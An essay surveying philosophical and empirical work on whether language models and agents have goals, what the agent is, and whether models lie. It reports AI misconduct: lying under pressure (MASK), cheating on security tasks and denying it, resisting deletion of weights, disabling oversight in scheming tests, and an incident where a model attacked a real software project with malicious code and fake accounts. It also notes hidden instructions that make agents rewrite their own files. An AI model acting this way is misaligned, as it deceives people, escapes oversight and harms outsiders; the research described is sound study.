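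The test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a low score doesn't show that the model has no goals. It may have another goal, such as finishing quickly, that it learned in training. The test excluded models that reason at length before they act, because they often invented the results of their own measurements.

### Looking for a goal inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that does reason first, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, and it could see the whole grid as text. The share of its moves that were the best possible fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids, which were 7 by 7 squares, to 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with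 the goal, made no significant difference, whereas a recording of moves would have failed these tests.

In another version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. This alone can't show whether the key was an end in itself for the model. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an end only through certain means, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end.

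Arghal and colleagues separated the two by removing the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of trials, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards it. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, its behaviour came partly from the goal in its instructions and partly from an association learned in training, which fits the patchwork picture.

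The researchers then trained probes to read the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, and on average put the goal less than two squares from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent would have been right on the grid the probes recovered. This suggests that the model often moved sensibly toward a goal whose position it had slightly wrong. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. On average, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the recovered grid, so the probes had missed some of the information that guided the model.

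Another probe was used to test for plans. Just before the model moved, the probe could predict the next move 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. Before the model began to reason, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. These are signs of planning, though faint ones beyond a few steps ahead.

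It is less clear whether the model used the information the probes found. When the researchers altered its internal activity at a single stage where a probe could read the grid, its moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every stage at once, at certain positions in the text. A representationalist needs evidence that a particular state guides action, and this experiment provides only part of that evidence.

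### Preferences that don't motivate

Models can also state preferences consistently without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were government policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among people of a particular country or religion, or among animals of a particular species. A ranking inferred from some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 percent of its other choices. By the prediction test, the models seemed to have clear desires.

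The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text would fund.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won (50 percent is chance) |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
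| An added appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could clearly do better, but offering them something they had ranked highly made no reliable difference. One explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but then it's hard to explain why harmful outcomes made their work worse. Another is that a model resembles a conscientious translator, who works equally well whoever benefits, unless the job would do serious harm.

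The rankings predicted how the models answered questions about outcomes, but not how hard they worked to achieve those outcomes. An interpretationist should conclude that the rankings are accurate but not very powerful evidence of desires. The seven models tested did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might behave differently.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares how language models and people choose their own goals in a learning experiment. Most of the models leaned more towards easy goals than people did and repeated their last choice more often. Most also favoured whichever goal came first in the list, which people did not. If a model picks a goal because of its place in a list, that choice is weak evidence of a preference for the goal itself.

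### Whether agency depends on the frame

All these tests require someone to decide what counts as the system and as its action, and which goals to consider. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises attempts to measure goals from behaviour alone. In Arghal and colleagues' summary, the objection is that such methods may falter when goals are vague, the agent is uncertain or several agents are involved.

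David Abel and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that how much agency a system has always depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe the system. They consider the ability to adapt and properties much like the 2009 conditions, and argue that each depends on such choices. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which causes make it the source of an action, which goals to count and what would qualify as adapting.

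How we describe a thermostat's behavior depends on which parts we count as the system and what we expected it to do. The metal strip alone only bends with the temperature, but together with the heater it keeps a room at 20 degrees. The heater's switching on and off looks like adaptation if we expected it to stay on all day, but not if we expected the thermostat to follow one fixed rule, because it never changes that rule.

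The answer depends on the frame, but once someone has fixed the frame, the thermostat's behaviour settles the answer. In the same way, a passenger sitting still on a train is motionless relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. Some frames are also more useful than others. Anything, even a falling rock, can be described as having the goal of doing exactly what it does, but that description predicts nothing new.

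People can disagree about a language agent even when they agree about everything it does. Someone who looks at the calculation of a single token won't see the agent pursuing a goal, because the calculation ends before anything in the world has changed. Someone who watches it spend an afternoon booking a museum ticket will see it run into failed pages, try again and finally get the ticket. Someone who also considers the person who asked for the ticket may say that this person was the only agent, and was using a complicated tool.

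## Which part would be the agent: model, character or files?

If an agent did book the museum ticket, it could have been the weights, a running copy of them, the conversation, the character that the text presents, or the whole language agent with its harness and files. These begin and end at different times, so whether the agent still exists can depend on which of them it is. If an operator deletes the memory file but keeps the weights, some accounts imply that the agent has been destroyed, and others that it has only lost its notes.

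### Weights, machines and conversations

A model's weights do nothing until a machine runs them, although people often say they are talking to a model, such as GPT-5. Two chess opponents could also both take advice from the same weights during a game. If the weights were the agent, that agent would be trying both to win the game and to stop itself from winning.

A machine in a data centre carries out the calculations, but it usually works on many people's conversations at once. The next message in any of them may go to a machine in another city.

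Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to a virtual entity that depends on a conversation's memory. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, whenever someone sends a message, software passes the whole conversation so far to whichever running copy of a model will handle the next step. Chalmers calls this copy the successor of the last one because it receives a record of everything that came before. A chain of successors is a thread, which can continue even if the operator switches models partway through.

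Chalmers argues in *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* that an online shopping cart is virtual in the same way. Different computers around the world may store the cart at different times, but a customer who puts a book in it will find the book there later. Chalmers also compares threads to the people in the television series *Severance* who have one set of memories at work and a separate set at home. If we count persons by their memories, each of these people's bodies has two persons, and many interlocutors could likewise share one set of weights.

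Chalmers claims only that these entities have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes that the museum opens at ten if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes this, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. Interpretationists would call these states real beliefs and desires, but Chalmers is only defining new words, so people who reject interpretationism can use them too. Chalmers admits the drawback that even very simple systems have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. A quasi-agent is therefore an agent in something like the thin sense, and whether it is more than that remains open.

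Congdon objects that a thread may have very little unity. Software could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and the reply would probably still make sense. This is less of a problem for Chalmers than it seems, because a thread is defined by the history that each copy passes on. Congdon's other example is harder to answer. A user can tell a helpful assistant to behave like a villain or produce only computer code. The thread then continues although nearly all the quasi-desires have changed, so a thread preserves memories better than aims.

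The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no single interlocutor persists through a conversation with a chatbot, and calls the impression that one does the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that doctors bring their own brains and histories to the notes, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights and receive only the text. The comparison therefore works poorly for copies of one model, but better when the operator has switched to a different model.

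### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that it is the character that has a mind. They rely on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it lets people describe or predict something more briefly than by listing every detail. Suppose a user scolds a chatbot for being condescending, and for the rest of the conversation it is quick to apologise. This behaviour is much easier to predict from what the character has learned about the user than from billions of weights.

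But the same seems true of characters in games, which don't have minds. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons, with Roberta as a queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court. He can also predict it from Roberta's wish to play the queen well. This second explanation still works when Roberta forgets her part and they stop to discuss the rules, so the best explanation needs only the two players' minds.

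To show that a chatbot's character is different, Keeling and Street have to rule out two other places where the mind might be:

- It might belong to the model, as the queen's apparent mind belongs to Roberta. They answer that several models may contribute to one character. They also cite evidence that, outside conversations, a model trained as an assistant behaves much like a base model, whose output psychology doesn't help to explain.
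- It might exist only in the user's imagination, like the mind of Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. They answer that a second castaway would have no reason to agree with Chuck about what Wilson thinks. Two chatbot users can each predict whether a character will refuse a request, and its reply will show who was right.

The mind must then belong to the character. On this account, a character can survive a change of model, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* continues when a new man takes over the role. A sudden change of personality, for instance after a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, may replace one character with another. A simple instruction to talk like a pirate probably creates no mind, because the instruction is enough to explain the output.

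The weakest step in Keeling and Street's argument is the claim that there is no mind behind the character. The model's training explains why one character gives way to another when a user asks, and why the standard assistant is so similar across millions of separate conversations. Keeling and Street could reply that training explains this without giving the model any aims of its own, as a design explains what a clock does. That is plausible, but further experiments could show otherwise. Their whole case also depends on interpretationism, which they call plausible but don't defend, and leaves open whether characters are conscious.

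### Playing a part

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more cautious. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he prefers to say that a simple chatbot plays the part of someone who has beliefs. This lets people use ordinary words for its behaviour without expecting it to be like a person in other ways. Someone who says that ChatGPT "thinks" a certain player won Wimbledon expects to be able to discuss tennis with it, and may expect a good deal more, whereas nobody who says that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold expects to discuss the weather with it.

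One reason for caution is that a simple chatbot without tools can't compare its words with the world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of a pot that may or may not contain water, which a person can check by walking over and looking.

A conversation also doesn't pick out a single character. Suppose a user asks an assistant for its favourite painter and gets "Vermeer", then regenerates the answer and gets "Goya". Both answers fit everything the assistant had written before. Shanahan therefore describes a model as playing a set of possible characters at once, with each randomly sampled word ruling some of them out.

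Shanahan also thinks that a chatbot has no needs or desires of its own, not even a desire to help, whereas a human actor playing Hamlet wants to be on the stage. If a chatbot says it wants to survive, that is in his view part of the role, because it has no body, personal history or memory of its life.

But the difference between playing a part and acting for real shrinks when a model has tools. If it plays an assistant who buys a ticket, and the harness carries out its commands, the purchase is real. Shanahan says there is then little difference between playing the part and having the intention. With a longer life and a lasting memory, it might eventually make sense to say that the model has needs and desires too. Many language agents now have memory files, which partly meet the memory condition.

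### Beliefs and desires written in files

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat the whole language agent as the thing with a mind, and take its beliefs and desires to be sentences in its files.

Their main case is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with language agents. Each agent starts with a written account of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds whatever the agent observes to a file called a memory stream. GPT-3.5 rates the memories for importance, helps select the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The agent can revise the plan if something unexpected happens.

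One agent's description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, it would be hard to see what connected these conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that an agent of this kind believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". The program and the model must also use these sentences in the right way.

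They argue that this counts as belief and desire on nearly all the leading theories, except those that require conscious experience. For example, if desiring a party means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system without feelings can't desire one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the features of belief, and would count a system with only the other features as a borderline case.

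There is some independent reason to think sentences in files can work as beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that could name a celebrity's parent from training, but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models could do both when the fact was in their context window. A fact that the harness loads from a file can therefore guide a wider range of answers than one in the weights, as a belief should.

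But the files can't hold everything that a Smallville agent believes. An agent that serves coffee at the party relies on knowing that coffee is a drink, which nobody wrote down. Such background knowledge is in the model's weights. The memory stream is also long, and a sentence in it affects what the agent does only if the software selects it. The sentences work as beliefs only as parts of a larger system, which is a reason to regard that system, rather than the files, as the agent.

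### An agent made of text files

*Autoreflection* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a volunteer-developed harness that works with any language model. An OpenClaw agent keeps its name in IDENTITY.md, its personality in SOUL.md and its long-term memories in MEMORY.md. Another file wakes it on a schedule. The SOUL.md in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes the lines "You get bored easily" and, about the files, "They're how you persist."

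Suppose Nadia has an OpenClaw agent called Juno. SOUL.md contains its aim, to get Nadia into good exhibitions cheaply, and MEMORY.md contains a museum's address and her preference for Saturdays. Someone could rewrite the aim, replace the model, copy the files to another computer, or leave them unread. The table shows what each account probably implies about these cases, including some implications its defenders haven't stated.

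| If Juno is | New aim, same model | New model, same files | Files copied | Files unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same agent with new instructions | A different agent | One agent with two sets of notes | The same agent without its notes |
| A running copy | The same agent until that copy stops | A different agent | Two agents, if two copies run | The same agent without its notes |
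| A thread | The same entity with a new quasi-desire | The same entity, if its history carries over | Two entities that share a past | No entity, unless a conversation is running |
| A character | Perhaps a new character | The same character, if the new model can play it | Two characters, alike at first | Only a potential character |
| The whole language agent | The same agent with a new desire | The same agent with a new part, or its successor | Two agents with the same beliefs and desires | An agent that lacks those beliefs and desires |

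Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tried both rewriting the aim and replacing the model in real OpenClaw agents. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents differed from a standard one only in SOUL.md, and four others had a different model.

| What varied | Shortest average message (words) | Longest average message (words) |
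|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, with the same model | 9 | 261 |
| The model, with the same SOUL.md | 92 | 216 |

An agent with a quarrelsome personality file (SOUL.md) used a phrase expressing disagreement about once every three sentences. The standard agent did so about once every nine sentences, and the most quarrelsome of the other models about once every five. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file had the largest effect.

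The lead is smaller than it looks, because the agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely. Without it, the shortest average in the SOUL.md group rises to 84 words, and the two ranges are fairly similar. The SOUL.md agents also received a reminder at every session to follow their personality file, while those with new models were told only to engage with the site. Each version ran as a single agent, and the measurements concern style more than aims. Still, the experiment shows that a page of text can change an agent's behavior about as much as a new model does.

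A session log can't show which change would produce a different agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds that OpenClaw records a change of model as one more event in the log of a continuing session. That is convenient for investigators, but it reflects a programmer's choice about how to keep records. A critic who identifies Juno with the weights could read the same log as showing one agent handing its work to another.

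If Nadia copies Juno's files to a second computer and starts both, she may end up with two tickets for Saturday. Both start with the same memories, but neither receives a record of what the other does. For practical purposes they are two agents, even if the same weights produce the text for both.

Asking the model whether its copy is the same agent would not help much. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short question-and-answer texts about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, and others that they were a running copy, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The texts contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described an identical system running elsewhere and asked each model whether that system was itself.

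| What the model had learned that it was | Answered that the other system was itself |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before this training) | under 1% |
| Its weights | 70% |
| Its goal | 80% |
| Its preferences | 83% |
| A running copy | 0% |

The training also affected what the models chose to protect. Models that had learned they were their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. But they approved a shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical system would take over, and only 18 percent of the time if the replacement was unrelated. The models were choosing between options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. If the pattern holds when models act, a developer could partly decide what an agent's concern for itself covers by writing a description of the agent.

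**Leaving the files unread.** According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the OpenClaw harness loads MEMORY.md in private sessions but never in group chats. Juno could therefore tell Nadia the museum's address in private, but have to look it up when her friends asked in a group. One could say that Juno still has the belief in the group but can't recall it, or that it has the belief only in private. But if nobody ever runs Juno again, none of the accounts gives a reason to call the files an agent.

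### How a text can set an aim

Changing one line in SOUL.md could make Juno search for expensive tickets instead of cheap ones, perhaps for months. That line would explain Juno's goal better than any fact about the weights or the harness. But it has no effect until the harness loads it and a model responds to it. Similarly, a will determines who gets a house, sometimes against the wishes of everyone still alive, but executors have to carry it out.

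An agent called Ada, described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), shows how a store of text can seem to be an agent. Ada runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its character comes from a document that lists eleven values, and software inserts a fixed statement of Ada's identity before every reply. The designers changed none of the model's weights, so only the text and the software that supplies it distinguish Ada from other uses of the model. But the text is not Ada, because the document has no effect without a model that can apply the values to new situations.

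Suppose Juno can edit its own SOUL.md. It notices that Nadia never enjoys crowded exhibitions, and adds "Avoid opening weekends" to the file. The aim now depends partly on what Juno has found out, so it is less plausible that Nadia simply wrote it. But *Autoreflection* warns that outsiders can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and so lead it to rewrite its own SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues let none of their agents edit that file, because earlier agents' personalities had drifted.

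### Predictors without goals

If aims can come from a text or a harness, it may be possible to build a very capable system without any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are. A base model continues a text as its author might have, even if that author wants to deceive. Scientist AI would instead treat the text as evidence and estimate whether its claims are true.

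Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system in research. They also want it to estimate the probability that another AI's next action will cause harm, so that software can block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

Whether such a system becomes an agent depends largely on how developers train it. By Butlin's standard, a base model is not an agent because its outputs don't affect what it sees next during training. That reason might not apply to a predictor that learned from events its own forecasts had influenced. For example, a forecast that an exhibition will sell out can come true because it makes people rush to buy tickets. Rewarding the predictor for accuracy might then teach it to choose forecasts that bring about what they predict. Developers also have reason to be careful with training texts, because Hao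 and Ho found that purely descriptive ones changed what their models chose. But those models had already learned to be assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that a pure predictor would acquire preferences this way.

Even a predictor with no goals could become part of an agent, as a short program is enough to show:

1. The program lists some possible commands and asks the predictor how likely Nadia is to have a Saturday ticket if the harness runs each one.
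2. The predictor gives 70 percent for trying the museum's website, 40 percent for a resale site and 5 percent for doing nothing.
3. The program runs the command with the highest figure, and the website turns out to be broken.
4. The program adds this result to the record and asks again. The website now gets 10 percent, so the program tries the resale site.

The predictor only answers questions of fact, but the combination of predictor and program is an agent in the thin sense, because it pursues a ticket and changes its approach when something fails. If someone swapped the effects of two commands and the predictor learned of it, the program would swap its choices too.

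A defender of Scientist AI can reply that the goal is in the question the program sends to the predictor, and that the predictor is no more an agent than an atlas is when a traveller uses it to choose a road. This seems right, and it fits the case of Juno, where a line of text sets the aim and the whole system pursues it. But it limits what the design can guarantee, because anyone who can question the predictor and act on the answers could write such a program in an afternoon without changing the predictor.

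## Intentions, lying and deception in language models

Nobody would call a guidebook a liar for giving the wrong opening hours. A hotel receptionist who gives the same wrong hours may be lying or mistaken, depending on what she believes and what she wants the guest to believe. People often say that language models lie. Whether this is true depends on what lying requires and on how models behave in experiments designed to distinguish lies from mistakes.

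### Lying, deceiving and misleading

Suppose the museum opens every day, and a visitor comes across the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays".

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use the philosopher James Mahon's definition of lying. To lie is to state something one believes to be false, intending the hearer to accept it as true. The receptionist lies if she tells her guest that the museum is closed on Mondays, believing that it is open and wanting him to think otherwise. On this definition a lie can be true. If the museum had started closing on Mondays without her knowledge, her statement would be true, but she would still have lied.

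Intentional deception differs from lying because it has to succeed and doesn't require a statement. If the guest checks the museum's website and isn't fooled, the receptionist has lied without deceiving him. If she leaves an outdated leaflet where he will find it, and he believes it, she has deceived him without stating anything.

Biologists use "deception" in a looser, functional sense. Some female fireflies copy the flashes of another species' females and eat the males that respond. Some orchids look so much like female bees that male bees try to mate with them and so pollinate them. In each case, the signal persists because it misleads the animals that receive it. An orchid has no beliefs or intentions, so functional deception doesn't require an agent.

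Training could produce this kind of deception in a language model. Suppose a rival gallery trains a chatbot with a reward for every gallery ticket it sells. If visitors who read that the museum is closed on Mondays tend to buy gallery tickets, training will favour that sentence. A chatbot that produces the same sentence only because its training text was out of date is wrong but not deceptive.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition for machines in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They describe an interaction with a causal model, which sets out how each party's choices depend on other things and what follows from them. One system deceives another about a proposition if:

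1. it intentionally causes what the other does;
2. the other believes the proposition, which is false;
3. it does not believe the proposition itself.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour. Roughly, a system believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true, and would act differently on observing that it was false. A system intentionally causes a result if it acts for the sake of that result, and would be willing to act differently if the result were already guaranteed. Engineers could test the gallery's chatbot on a visitor who was certain to buy a gallery ticket anyway. If the chatbot gave this visitor the museum's correct hours, that would suggest it gave other visitors false hours to sell tickets.

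| Sense | Does it need an agent? | When "The museum is closed on Mondays" is an example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No | The guidebook's author had old information |
| Lying | Yes, one with beliefs and intentions | The receptionist thinks it is false and wants her guest to believe it |
| Deceiving with intent | Yes, one with beliefs and intentions | The guest believes her |
| Functional deception | No | Training favoured the sentence because it misled visitors into buying gallery tickets |
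| Ward and colleagues' definition | Yes, but only in the thin sense | The chatbot acts elsewhere as though the museum is open, and misleads a visitor in order to sell a ticket |

Ward and colleagues' definition, like the behavioural tests of goals, doesn't exclude Block's lookup robot. The definition is useful for testing machines, but someone who thinks the robot has no mind will not accept that it can lie.

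### Whether a model asserts anything

A system can lie only if it states things, and ordinary grammar makes this condition easy to miss. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" already presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its output must have the function of describing how things are, and others must be able to sanction it when it goes wrong, as people do when they stop relying on a friend who keeps giving bad directions. Butlin and Viebahn think base models fail the first requirement, and that models trained further for correctness may meet it but fail the second.

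One reply is that developers respond to false answers by retraining the model. But retraining is not necessarily a sanction, just as repairing a clock doesn't punish it. A language agent with a lasting reputation might come closer to meeting the requirement. If people stopped dealing with it after it gave false information, and it took more care in order to win them back, their distrust would affect it much as it affects a person.

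Butlin and Viebahn also consider assertions that people make through a machine. A museum that puts a chatbot on its website might be informing visitors through it, as it does through a recorded telephone message. But someone at the museum approved the recording, while perhaps no one there read or believed what the chatbot wrote. The museum might assert something false this way, but it would not be lying, since no one there intended to mislead anyone.

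Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but users make believe that someone is talking. Make-believe can still teach us about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a museum's hours can imagine that a helpful person is answering, and learn the hours.

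Weizenbaum thought that people who confided in his simple chatbot, as his secretary did, were deluded. Mallory thinks they were more probably imagining that it was intelligent. The secretary could rationally imagine this while believing that it wasn't, whereas it would be irrational for her both to believe and not to believe it. If Mallory is right, a chatbot lies only within a fiction, as a villain in a play does.

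But make-believe needs a participant. A person who receives an email from an AI system posing as a human will normally believe, rather than imagine, that a human sent it. Mallory accepts that people are sometimes deluded about chatbots, and offers the theory only for those that existed at the time. The theory fits a conversation with what the person knows is a chatbot better than a message from an AI system posing as a human.

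In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. They argue that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in at least a weak sense, because it produces text without concern for truth. A bullshitter in the stronger sense also tries to mislead people about what he or she is up to, which would require intentions.

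The charge of indifference to truth is hard to sustain if a model's falsehoods depend on what is true. Suppose a model gives the museum's correct hours when asked plainly, and false hours only when it has been told to fill the gallery's Monday tour. Its answers then vary with the situation as a liar's do, which indifference doesn't explain.

The same pattern bears on an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Mallory describes. Williams held that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion, and that machines have no such choice. A model that gives both true and false answers to the same question is at least not limited to one or the other, though this doesn't prove that it chooses between them.

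### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to find out how often models show this pattern. For each of more than 1,500 examples, they proceeded as follows:

1. They asked the model a neutral factual question three times. If it was a yes-or-no question, they also asked two indirect questions about the same fact. They counted a consistent answer as the model's belief.
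2. They gave the model a prompt that created a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
3. Another language model read the answers and worked out what each implied about the fact, and a program compared the results.
4. They counted a contradiction as a lie, but not an evasive reply or a case where the model had no consistent belief.

By this measure, a model would be lying if it answered "open" to the neutral questions and then wrote "closed" in an advertisement for the gallery. If it answered "closed on Mondays" every time, it would be wrong but honest.

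The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among ten listed models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 percent. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4 percent of the time, so small differences between models may mean little.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to know more but be less honest. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how often models answered neutral questions correctly, where 1 would be a perfect match, and −0.60 with honesty. A test that only counted false answers would have missed the decline in honesty, because the larger models would have looked better by making fewer mistakes.

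MASK is good evidence that models produce falsehoods when they are able to give the truth. It is weaker evidence of lying in Mahon's sense, because Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into their scenarios and didn't test whether the models had it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests for disinformation. A human ghostwriter who completes a false press release helps a client deceive the public, but may not have asserted anything. Some of the benchmark's lies may therefore belong to the user, or to a character the model was playing.

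This explanation works less well for a third kind of prompt, which tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it produced earlier. A newer result is also about models' own conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on computer-security tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Such a false denial is closer to an everyday lie than a press release is, but it could be a mistake if the model didn't regard its shortcut as cheating. Researchers could check by showing the model the same shortcut in another model's log and asking whether that was cheating.

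### The warning from ape-language research

Some of AISI's own researchers have warned against reading too much into such results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with people's.

Those attempts seemed to go well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange, with no apparent grammar. The evidence better fitted the explanation that Nim signed more or less at random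 until he got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues blame excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' strong desire for it to be true, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal and that nothing else mattered, let it discover that its developers wanted something different, and reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Such an instruction may cue the behaviour, as the trainers cued Nim. The experiment shows what a model can do more clearly than what it tends to do without such an instruction.

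Summerfield and colleagues' criticism also applies to the word "lie". A model that gives a wrong answer when told to may only be following the instruction. They don't dismiss the danger, but they want researchers to state their hypotheses, include control conditions and avoid mental language that the evidence doesn't justify.

Researchers who study scheming can reply that one clear case can establish that a model is capable of a behavior, even if it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. They can also reply that an early warning may be worth having when the possible harm is great. Summerfield and colleagues accept that publishing preliminary findings can sometimes be useful. They also give reasons to expect scheming, including that training text describes many human schemes and that reinforcement learning tends to exploit badly specified rewards.

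Language models also allow better experiments than apes did, because researchers can restore the text and run the model again. They can return a model to almost exactly the same moment 25 times, changing one thing about the situation each time, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim. AISI used this method after one of its own tests went wrong.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI ran an exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agents had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected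 with the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of this conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Semafor reported that the model "lied" and contrasted this with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. The constitution says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

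In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI write more cautiously that the model incorrectly stated that its target was simulated and probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning".

The two descriptions largely concern different falsehoods. Anthropic's phrase covers what Mythos 5 told other people, including that its accounts belonged to humans. Mythos 5 had created the accounts itself, so ignorance is unlikely to explain that claim. AISI's phrase covers what the model wrote about the maintainer in its own reasoning, which could have been an honest mistake.

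The second falsehood affects how we judge the first. A trainee detective who gives a false name to an actor in an exercise isn't being dishonest in the ordinary sense. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its fake identities were more like the trainee's false name.

Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point where the model was about to submit the code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

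With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed some version of this split, but the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would cause harm, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

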